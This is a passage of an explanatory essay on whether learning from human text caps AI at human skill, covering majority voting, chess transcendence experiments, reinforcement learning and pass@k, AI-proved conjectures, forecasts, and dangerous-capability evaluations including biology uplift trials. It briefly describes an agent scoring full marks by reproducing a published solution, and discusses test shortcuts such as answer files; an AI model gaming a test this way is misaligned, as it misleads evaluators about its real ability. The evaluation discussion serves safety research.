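The gain depends on the judges making different mistakes. If they all learned from the same textbook and always give the same answer, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as each judge. If a common misconception leaves each judge with only a 40% chance of being right, voting makes things worse, and the majority is right just 25% of the time.

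A language model can hold something like a vote, depending on how the software around it picks tokens. A well-trained model gives each answer roughly the probability with which people give it. If 60% of writers answer a question correctly and the software picks answers with the model's probabilities, the output is right 60% of the time, so nothing has improved. But most software has a setting called temperature, T, which changes the probabilities before the choice:

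new probability of an answer = p^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of p^(1/T) over all the answers)

Here p is the model's original probability for that answer. If two answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the more popular one has a 60% chance of being picked at T = 1, 69% at T = 0.5 and 98% at T = 0.1. At very low temperatures the software almost always picks the most popular answer, as a majority vote would.

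Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that, without lowering the temperature, a model trained on experts' answers can't beat the best expert's average score. The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question and that the model matches the training data perfectly, which makes the model's average score equal to the average of the experts' scores. The proof doesn't cover a model whose software picks the most popular answer.

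### A chess model that beat its teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested this with small chess models of 50 million weights. The training data came from about a billion games played by people on the website Lichess in 2023. One model trained only on games between players with ratings up to 1000, another on games up to 1300, and a third on games up to 1500. The models learned to predict the text of each game one character at a time. They were not given the players' ratings or the rules of chess.

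Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At higher temperatures, their advantage over those players shrank or disappeared. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them at any temperature.

The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions. In games by the weakest-trained model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. We would expect this if weak players usually make reasonable moves and occasionally blunder, each in their own way, because choosing the most popular move would then avoid most of the blunders.

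Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed to improve because its training games were less varied. If stronger players tend to make the same mistakes, a vote can't remove those mistakes. They measured how much players' choices differed in common positions and found the smallest differences in the games up to 1500. The explanation is plausible, but measuring only common positions leaves out most of the middle of the game.

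The experiment refutes the strict claim that an imitator can never beat its sources. It didn't produce a strong chess player, since even the weakest version of Stockfish had a rating of about 1550. Zhang and colleagues warned that their result isn't evidence that models can find solutions "that a human expert would be incapable of devising". The blog essay *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* interprets the result as a way of extracting varied human knowledge and making it more useful. This interpretation fits the view of models as a cultural technology.

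### Putting together what no one knew

A vote helps only if the right answer is the most common one. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied two other ways a model could surpass its sources. They invented thousands of facts about fictional people and places, gave simulated experts different parts of them, and trained language models on short texts the experts wrote.

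When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts but made independent mistakes, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperatures. The experts' wrong answers were spread over many alternatives, so the right answer could be the most common one even though few experts gave it.

In the next experiment, the experts had specialties and tended to write about what they knew, so the model learned about each topic mostly from people who understood it. With enough experts, its accuracy was nearly perfect, even when each knew just 1% of the facts. This wouldn't work if the people who wrote most about a topic understood it least. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, notes that this may be true of conspiracy theories, and that a model that writes about water like a hydrologist will also write about astrology like an astrologer.

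The hardest test used questions that no expert could answer alone, such as where a certain painter's teacher was born. One expert might know who the teacher was, and another might know the teacher's birthplace. To show the model what such questions look like, Abreu and colleagues added 80,000 examples that combined two facts from a single specialty to the training data. The model then correctly answered 34% of the questions that crossed specialties, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it wrote down the intermediate step, such as the teacher's name, its accuracy rose above 60%.

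Writing the step down helps because it splits a question that none of the model's sources could answer into two, each of which at least one source could. The results show that a model can give correct answers that none of its sources could have given, but may do so unreliably even when it has learned both facts it needs. Abreu and colleagues say that their account doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

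Cunningham suggests that large models already combine knowledge in this way. GPT-3 did fairly well in Catalan, although only about 0.02% of the words in its training data were Catalan. It could therefore probably state facts in Catalan that no Catalan speaker knew. But in 2023 Cunningham could not find a clear example of a question that a language model could answer accurately and no person could.

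### Models that do more than imitate

The imitation argument also assumes that language models learn only to reproduce what people write, which is true of base models at most. In post-training, developers often reward outputs that human raters prefer. People can recognize a good summary or a beautiful picture without being able to produce one, so a model that learns from their judgments may do better than one that learns from their work. In one experiment that Cunningham describes, raters preferred summaries written by a model trained this way to human ones 70% of the time. He cautions that the people who wrote the human summaries may not have been trying to produce what the raters wanted.

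Silver and Sutton think that relying on raters also limits a model, because it can't learn a better strategy if the rater doesn't appreciate it. Checking a game score, whether a program works or whether a proof is valid avoids this problem. Developers now use such checks widely in reinforcement learning, so even if imitation capped the skill of base models, the cap wouldn't necessarily apply to finished models.

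### Four possible ceilings

People who discuss a "human-level" limit often have different limits in mind. It helps to separate at least four possibilities.

| Possible ceiling | What a model at this level could do | What could take it further |
|---|---|---|
| The best single author | Play chess as well as the best player in its training data | Combining many authors |
| The best author in each field, combined | Match a leading lawyer on law and a leading chemist on chemistry | Connecting facts that no one author had put together |
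| Everything that follows from what people have written | Prove any theorem that follows from published axioms, or find any flaw in published code | New observations |
| No human ceiling | Also learn from experiments that nobody has run | More computing, time or better instruments |

The chess models passed the best single author in their training data, though only by avoiding mistakes. A model that matched the best author in every field would already be more capable overall than any person, because nobody is a leading expert in everything. It might still say only things that some expert already knew.

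Cunningham makes a similar distinction. In his strictest sense, a model is superhuman only if its answer to each question is better than the best human answer. A majority vote can never meet that standard, because the winning answer is always one that somebody gave. To meet it, a model would have to connect separate facts, find patterns that people have missed, or use knowledge that people have but can't put into words.

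Much of what follows from experts' writing is unknown to the experts. Silver and Sutton give new theorems as an example of insights that existing human data can't capture. The theorems aren't in the data, but if the axioms and rules of logic are, everything needed to prove them is there. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD also followed from source code that anyone could read. But the result of an experiment that nobody has run may not follow from any existing text.

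A conclusion can also follow from a text and still be too hard to derive in practice. The number 8051 determines its prime factors, and so does a product of two primes with hundreds of digits, but the factors of the second are vastly harder to find. For most purposes, then, time and computing power will limit what new knowledge can be derived from human text, possibly long before the information in the text does.

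A limit on each model also wouldn't necessarily limit a large group of them. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a Google DeepMind report arguing that enough human-level systems could amount to superintelligence. In its example, a thousand copies grow tenfold each year, reaching 100 million after five years. Copies of one model could divide up an enormous research project, but they would probably gain less from voting than 11 independent judges do, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

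### From possible to actual

These arguments show at most that learning from human text doesn't rule out a superhuman model, not that training will produce one. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* makes the same concession, and treats it as a separate question whether modern designs, training methods and data are good enough.

One difficulty is that a deep discovery may barely reduce the loss. Suppose one token in a million in a corpus gives the position of a planet, and knowing the laws of motion would reduce the loss on those tokens by 3. The average loss would fall by only 0.000003. Training might improve the model's spelling, style and general knowledge for a very long time before the model learned those laws. The model might also learn only a rough rule that predicts most positions fairly well. The same website mentions studies in which language models trained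 on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

Even if a model has learned something no person knows, an ordinary question may not elicit that knowledge. Cunningham imagines a model that has found a pattern astronomers have missed in the movements of Venus. If someone asks it where Venus will be on 16 June, it may give the answer an astronomer would give, because that is what usually follows such a question in human text. If the prompt is instead "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the most likely continuation is the true position. A base model could therefore look limited to human knowledge only because the prompt led it to predict a human's answer.

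Tests can also fail to detect superhuman skill. Many benchmarks count an answer as right if it matches the answer people gave. If those people got 5% of the questions wrong, a model that was always right would score 95%, and one that copied their mistakes would score 100%. For some tasks, such as deciding what an ordinary sentence means, Cunningham thinks that human judgment largely defines the right answer, so there is little room to exceed it.

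A fair test of whether imitation limits a model to human skill would use a base model and questions whose answers people can check without relying on an expert's opinion, such as the factors of a number or the result of a new measurement. If a model that has also gone through reinforcement learning succeeds, that can show that the finished system isn't limited to human skill, but not how much of that skill the model could have gained from human text alone.

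## What reinforcement learning and recent discoveries show about the limit

An imitation cap would apply most directly to base models. Developers also train the leading models on problems whose answers a program can check.

### Training on checked answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program called a verifier scores each of the model's attempts, giving 1 for success or 0 for failure. In mathematics it usually compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against a set of tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

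In base training, the target is always the next token of a text in the corpus. This kind of reinforcement learning scores whether a solution is correct rather than whether it matches a text, so a correct solution scores 1 even if nobody has ever used the method, and a perfect imitation of a textbook author's mistake scores 0. People still supply many of the problems and answers, but they don't need to know how to solve them, as in Yudkowsky's example of the factored numbers.

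However, this training can only reinforce attempts that the model actually produces. Suppose one approach to a problem works, and the model takes it with probability p. In the simplest case, a single adjustable number z determines this probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The average reward is then p, and a small increase in z raises it at a rate of p(1 − p). When p is 1/2, the rate is 0.25. When p is 0.001, the rate is about 0.001, so learning is 250 times slower, and when p is 0 there is no learning. In practice, training also uses only a sample of attempts. If p is 0.001 and the model makes eight attempts, there is a 99% chance that all of them fail and there is nothing to reward.

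Some researchers therefore think that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what the base model could already do occasionally. Others think it can create new skills.

### At least one success in k tries

Researchers often investigate this with a measure called pass@k, which is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k tries. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per try on 90 out of 100 problems and no chance on the other 10. After reinforcement learning, it has a 70% chance per try on 75 of the problems and no chance on the other 25. (These numbers are invented.) The expected scores are:

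| Tries per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 36% | 75% |
| 32 | 73% | 75% |
| 128 | 90% | 75% |

The trained model is far better on a single try, but the base model can solve more problems if it gets enough tries.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries per problem. A perplexity analysis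 also indicated that the base models could already have produced the trained models' solutions.

With that many tries, a model might get some answers right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to school mathematics problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are even less likely in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

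A capability requires reliable success, and one success in 128 tries isn't reliable. By this definition, reinforcement learning gives a model new capabilities even if the base model could have produced all the same solutions. Yue and colleagues themselves point out that even picking tokens at random, which takes no skill, would eventually produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of tries.

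A rare success is useful only if someone can recognize it. If a program can pick out the one correct answer in 128, a base model and that program together can solve the problem reliably. Without such a check, the user has 128 answers and no good way to choose among them.

Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the training methods of the time and suggested that longer training or repeated interaction with an environment might produce different results. They also found that distillation, in which a model trains on the output of a stronger one, did expand the range of problems the trained model could solve.

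### New abilities from more reliable steps

The score at large k combines gains and losses, so it can fall even if a model has learned to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports an experiment that followed the problems a base model had failed in all 256 tries. Some of these became solvable during reinforcement learning, both in the validation problems and in a separate benchmark. Some other problems that the base model had sometimes solved became unsolvable, and these losses increasingly offset the gains.

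Some of the gains may be luck. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. A second set of 256 tries would include a success 23% of the time, even without training. But a further experiment avoids this objection. After training only on problems with no successes in eight tries, the model had a higher pass@256 score than the base model on whole benchmarks of difficult problems.

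The losses may come from the sampling problem described above. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that they should occur mainly on problems that the base model rarely solves. Training can commit the model to a common wrong approach before the rare right one turns up among its attempts. The paper proposes a way to prevent this but says its method doesn't find solutions that the base model lacked.

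A third explanation makes the two sides of the dispute look less opposed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning falls exponentially with the number of steps. If every step has to be right, and each is right with probability r independently of the others, then

probability of solving an n-step problem = rⁿ

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has about one chance in 1.4 billion of solving a 200-step problem. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, the chance rises to 13%. In a case like this, the model gains a new ability by becoming more reliable at kinds of steps it could already do.

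This only works if the base model can already take each necessary step some of the time. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes theoretical work by Foster and colleagues showing that reinforcement learning often needs a base model that already covers the desired solutions well. It also describes experiments in which models learned to combine skills from base training, but says it is still unclear how far they can learn completely new ones. So human text may strongly affect what reinforcement learning can achieve without limiting it to human skill.

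### A proof on the third day

Exam problems are a poor test of whether AI systems are limited to human-level ability, because somebody already knows the answers. Open problems are a better test, and AI systems solved many of them in 2026.

One was a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. It concerns whether quantum computers can ever answer yes-or-no questions about random strings of bits with exponentially fewer looks at the string than ordinary computers need. After T looks, the quantum computer's probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies much, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it.

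PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) illustrates influence with the polynomial

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

where each x is 0 or 1. The influence of a bit is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is 0.04/2, or 0.02. The conjecture says that the largest influence is at least a fixed power of the polynomial's variance divided by its degree, however many bits there are. If that is true, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, simplifies the polynomial, and repeats this until the remaining bits hardly matter.

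Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, found the proof by running copies of a non-public Anthropic model in its own research system. The system had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it. PSI then gave the system related problems, and while working on them it improved the result twice.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gives two reasons for believing the proof: it has a Lean certificate, and human experts have gone through it and understood it. Four of those experts wrote *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), which explains how each main step relates to earlier work. The same four had settled a special case themselves in August.

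The proof shows that the whole system could solve a problem that specialists had worked on for years, but it is hard to tell how much each part contributed. Aaronson says he doesn't know what the harness contributed compared with the model. Lean's role is clearer, because it can identify which attempts are valid. If a system has a 1% chance of finding a valid proof on each independent attempt, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 300 attempts. A checker therefore makes large values of k useful in practice.

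In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture about Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. OpenAI said it had used a general-purpose reasoning model that it had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor given a scaffold for searching through proof strategies. This suggests that a specialized scaffold isn't always necessary for such results, though one may still help a great deal.

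### When the experts expected a different answer

On 18 October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very strongly only for short periods, so the focusing is much milder at a typical moment. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. People had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and Kakeya in three dimensions in 2025. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), the key to the proof was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. On 19 October, OpenAI had a version that passed the proof checker Lean.

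Published accounts give less detail about how the model searched for this proof. Huiberts reports in *Community and Company* that, according to OpenAI, an earlier batch of results from the same month took three hours of model time on average. That average excludes problems the system failed to solve. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was missing from that batch, because he assumed OpenAI had tried it. To judge a system's reliability, one would need to know how many open problems it attempted.

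In these cases the model had plenty of human work to build on, but no human proof of the final result. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes one such case, a problem he had worked on himself. The problem is to determine how quickly a team's chance of winning every copy of a game falls as the team plays more copies at once. Yuen had shown in 2016 that the chance falls at least polynomially, and an OpenAI model proved that it falls exponentially. He says the new proof starts where his paper left off and uses techniques that are "probably known, in some collective fashion" to specialists in two other fields. GPT-5.5 had made little progress when Yuen tried it on the problem a month earlier.

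This looks like a large-scale version of combining facts that no single author knew. The proof went beyond what any one author in the corpus had written because nobody had connected its parts, though a defender of the corpus view could say that people had supplied every part.

In two other cases, experts had mostly expected a different answer. The first concerns the time needed to multiply two n × n matrices, which grows roughly as n^ω. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps, and finding the value of ω had been a central problem since the late 1960s. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that many computer scientists were extremely confident that ω was 2. In November OpenAI's system proved that it is exactly 9/4, so doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, rather than the 4 they would have expected. Aaronson had never thought it would be much easier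 to prove any lower bound above 2 than to prove that P differs from NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

The other case is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to find out whether some choice of true-or-false values satisfies a logical formula grows exponentially with the number of values. Researchers had generally believed it, and 杨 reports that hundreds of papers relied on it. OpenAI's system proved it false, and the proof passed Lean's check.

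These two results matter for the imitation cap because a model that gave the most popular expert answer would have been wrong both times. Choosing the majority view helped the small chess models avoid blunders, but it can't explain how a system proves the majority wrong.

### What kind of limit the proofs refute

Together, these results show that current AI systems can go beyond what people have already worked out. They have surpassed both the best single author and the best authors in each field combined, at least in parts of mathematics and computer science.

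The recent proofs don't show that people could never have found them. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture given some more years. The lower bound on matrix multiplication is better evidence of a result that people were not close to, but it too follows from axioms anyone can read. Getting beyond everything that follows from human text would take new observations, so a theorem can't show whether a model can do it.

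The results also leave open whether pure imitation has a limit. Someone could test this by running a base model in the same research system, with the same number of attempts and Lean checking each one. If the base model also found the proof, reinforcement learning would not have been necessary. If it failed, imitation might still be enough with a larger model or more attempts.

Even that test would need a carefully chosen base model. Developers now include text generated by other models, and sometimes step-by-step reasoning, in the earlier stages of training. Distillation can pass on new problem-solving methods, so a recent base model may have learned some from systems trained with reinforcement learning. Its success would then be weak evidence of what a model can learn from human text alone.

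### Forecasts that expected a slower rise

If models level off near human skill, their progress should slow as they approach it. Few forecasters say outright that they rely on an imitation cap, so their forecasts test the idea only indirectly.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts, including several of his own, with what happened over 18 months. The table shows some of the largest misses. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming problems, and the task lengths are based on how long the tasks take people.

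| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: when AI would solve an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd, 2025: FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, 2025: LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters on the same panel: length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |

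(The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd's date refers to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow. Aaronson also mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, in November.)

We can't tell from the survey's median why researchers expected to wait thirty years. Some may have believed in a cap, and others may have thought the problems were extremely hard. Todd's own forecast is more informative. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers and "genuinely novel insights". His reasoning partly resembles the imitation argument, since it depends on the idea that AI's success on problems people have solved is weak evidence that it can solve problems they haven't.

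Todd also made mistakes unrelated to a cap. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, and many of his forecasts were halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also didn't fully appreciate that, at low benchmark scores, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecast that adds two points a year will therefore soon be far too low.

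Silver and Sutton thought that imitation was limited but expected reinforcement learning to get past the limit, and the proofs of 2026 are what one would expect if they were right. The idea of a limit on imitation leads to poor forecasts mainly when people apply it to systems that also learn by reinforcement.

The errors went in both directions. Todd found that company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and his own estimate of AI companies' revenue may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

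A later estimate bears on whether progress is slowing. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement, which comes from an index that combines many benchmarks, as 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

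If models were already levelling off, one would expect the opposite. But the estimate is quite uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method and falling to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Faster progress now also doesn't rule out a limit further ahead.

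METR guesses that AI's contribution accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that is roughly right, models are already helping to produce better models, and we can't reliably predict where progress will stop from the skill of the people who wrote the training data. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and it is less clear how far this evidence applies to more complex work.

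### Where no program can check the answer

These results are consistent with a narrower claim about the limits of AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They had frontier AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

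The way these systems learn and search gives some reason to expect such a gap. A verifier can score millions of attempts at a programming task, and Lean can pick out one valid proof from hundreds of failures. No program can check in the same way whether a research project was worth doing. Human reviewers can judge this, but they are slow and often disagree, and a project's value may not become clear for years. If a system produced one excellent research paper in 300 attempts, someone would still have to read all 300 to find it.

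Mathematics also includes open-ended work. People chose the conjectures in the cases above, and Aaronson and Ambainis had to notice that a question about quantum computers depended on a statement about polynomials. Lean also can't score how well a proof is explained. Huiberts complains that OpenAI released its October manuscripts without properly attributing ideas or presenting them consistently. Yuen found the reasoning document that came with the proof in his field "interesting but opaque". OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls its later manuscripts a form of "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organize the work of understanding them.

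These complaints are weak evidence about what the models can do. Huiberts blames the company for not bothering, and a model might write a much clearer paper if someone asked for one and revised it. Blanc and colleagues used Anthropic's public models while preparing their exposition of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, so AI can at least help with this kind of work. The rejected research papers are stronger evidence, because the agents attempted the whole task.

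Models fall behind people at judging which projects are worthwhile and at explaining proofs. A shortage of fast, reliable feedback explains this gap better than a limit on what models can learn by imitating human text, although experts also leave much of their judgment unwritten. The training data contains an enormous amount of human writing on both subjects, probably more than on some of the mathematics that AI has now extended, so it would be odd for models to lag there if human text were the main constraint.

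Open-ended work can improve even as the gap grows. If the success rate on verifiable tasks rises from 50% to 90% while the rate on open-ended ones rises from 10% to 25%, the gap grows from 40 points to 65, even though the open-ended rate has more than doubled. In September 2025 Aaronson wrote, in a passage Willison quotes, that AI "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" but could help an expert who was stuck. Fourteen months later, AI systems were proving major theorems, but agents had still failed to write an acceptable paper in the open-ended tests. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat those tests regularly with newer models and better scaffolds.

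## What dangerous-capability evaluations should test

Developers and governments test AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. They use the results to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs, so they mainly need to know how much more harm people could do with the model than without it. That depends on the model's weights, the software around the model, the people using it, and what those people already have. An evaluator who attributes an ability to the wrong part can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

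### Memorized procedures

If a model can recite a dangerous procedure, it makes little difference to a victim that the model couldn't have derived it, just as someone who has memorized a safe's combination can open it without being able to work the combination out.

One might reply that a memorized procedure adds no risk if it was already public, since anyone could have looked it up. But looking things up is often difficult. Suppose a harmful project requires ten facts, all of them on the web, and a novice with a search engine has an 80% chance of getting each one right. If the chances are independent, the novice gets all ten right with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If a model has memorized the same facts and states each one correctly 98% of the time, the probability rises to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The model has added nothing to human knowledge, but the novice is now more than seven times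 as likely to have every fact. (The numbers are invented.)

Memorization affects how far the danger extends. A model that can only recite will be less useful when a step goes wrong or the circumstances differ from those in the text. Evaluators can test this by changing the details of a task, just as they might change the numbers in a physics problem. They can then learn which situations the model could help with, but they shouldn't ignore those in which recitation is enough.

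The same goes for shortcuts. Shao and colleagues measure how much a shortcut inflates a test score with a simple difference:

inflation = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

In one example, an agent was supposed to find an efficient way to sort a list. It reproduced a published solution and got full marks, which is misleading if the test is meant to measure research ability. A safety test, though, should count a published solution, because a real attacker could copy it too, but not an answer file left on the test computer, which no attacker would have.

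Attributing a skill to the corpus can also make a model look safer than it is. If a developer removes dangerous texts from the training data and then tests the model without internet access, a low score shows only that the facts are missing from the weights. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when the prompt contained the relevant facts. If users will be able to give the model documents or a search tool, evaluators should test it with them.

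### Testing with tools, and against the alternatives

A developer's own test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. As Riegler and colleagues explain, it measures what that developer elicited with its own prompts, scaffold and budget, and an outsider with a better harness may elicit more. If an evaluator tries three scaffolds and the model completes 20%, 35% and 50% of the tasks, the evaluator can conclude that the model is able to complete at least 50%, provided that a fresh set of attempts confirms that the best result wasn't luck.

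Test results also depend on the computing budget. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, allowed Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt at attacking simulated networks. The model's performance was still improving at that limit, and the institute expected it to improve further with a larger budget. A report that gives only the success rate therefore doesn't show how much better an attacker with more money might do.

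Testing the model with good tools avoids that underestimate but can lead evaluators to credit the model with what the tools did. Riegler and colleagues' flaw-finding pipeline, for example, got a perfect score with a very small model. A regulator who saw only that result might restrict the model and leave the conventional tools responsible for the score available to everyone.

To find out what a new model adds, evaluators need to run the best available alternative in the same scaffold. Suppose a new model completes 60% of a set of attack simulations in an elaborate scaffold, while the best public model completes 20% in a plain scaffold and 55% in the elaborate one. Withholding the new model would reduce an attacker's success rate by only 5 points, even though its score is triple the public model's score in the plain scaffold. Such a small difference is realistic, because weaker models in purpose-built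 systems have outperformed stronger ones at finding and exploiting flaws, as *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes.

### How an uplift trial works

None of these tests includes a person, although many of the feared misuses require one. Uplift trials do include people. In the basic design, researchers recruit volunteers with a certain level of skill, randomly give half of them access to AI models, and let the other half use only the internet. Both groups attempt the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Because the groups are assigned at random, a large enough difference between their results is probably due to the models and not to talent or motivation.

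Researchers report the result in two ways:

uplift in percentage points = success rate with the model − success rate without it

risk ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

A rise from 1% to 4% and a rise from 20% to 80% both have a risk ratio of 4, but the first is an uplift of 3 percentage points and the second is an uplift of 60. Readers need the rates to judge what a fourfold increase means.

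The internet-only group is the baseline. Search engines now display AI-written answers, so researchers have to block or avoid those answers to keep AI out of this group. Comparing a model with a search engine shows what AI adds altogether. To learn what one new model adds, researchers would also need to give the comparison group the AI models that are already public.

Researchers can measure whether people finish a task, how many steps they complete, how long they take, or how experts rate their written plans. Finishing is closest to what matters, but if hardly anyone finishes, a trial can't detect much. Ratings of plans give more data, but they depend on experts' guesses about what would work.

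### Biology in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the companies' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 had only the internet.

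The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). This is no evidence of uplift, but with so few successes it is also only weak evidence against uplift. The 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. A trial of this size would probably have missed the effect even if models had doubled the true completion rate.

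Other measures looked slightly better for the models. People with access to a model were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that access increased success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, meaning no effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

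The result surprised most of the biologists and expert forecasters who had made predictions, according to METR (2026), an account by a researcher who helped run the trial. Models had already beaten 94% of expert virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Many people attributed the gap to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers gain from experience and can't easily put into words.

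*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis, suggests that the models' own mistakes were part of the reason. It looked at one task that began with choosing materials, a step that people could do entirely at a computer. Of the 60 people who had models and requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) then succeeded, which made the bench work look like the main obstacle.

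But many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues worked out from the laboratory notebooks that only 29 people had used a workable combination and method in their final attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice about what to use and how, and some 2026 models no longer make the same mistakes. The other 31 people might still have failed at the bench with the right materials, so 41% is an upper estimate of the success rate at that step. Still, an evaluator who attributed the whole failure to poor bench skills would expect better models to make little difference, and that forecast now looks poor.

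### Biology on a computer and on paper

Uplift was much larger in a study that involved no laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts who had no AI help on three of the four tests with an expert baseline.

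The study had a weaker design than the laboratory trial. Only the 47 participants with technical backgrounds were assigned to a condition at random. The other ten alternated between working with and without models. The participants also knew which condition they were in, which is unavoidable in such studies and may have affected how hard they tried.

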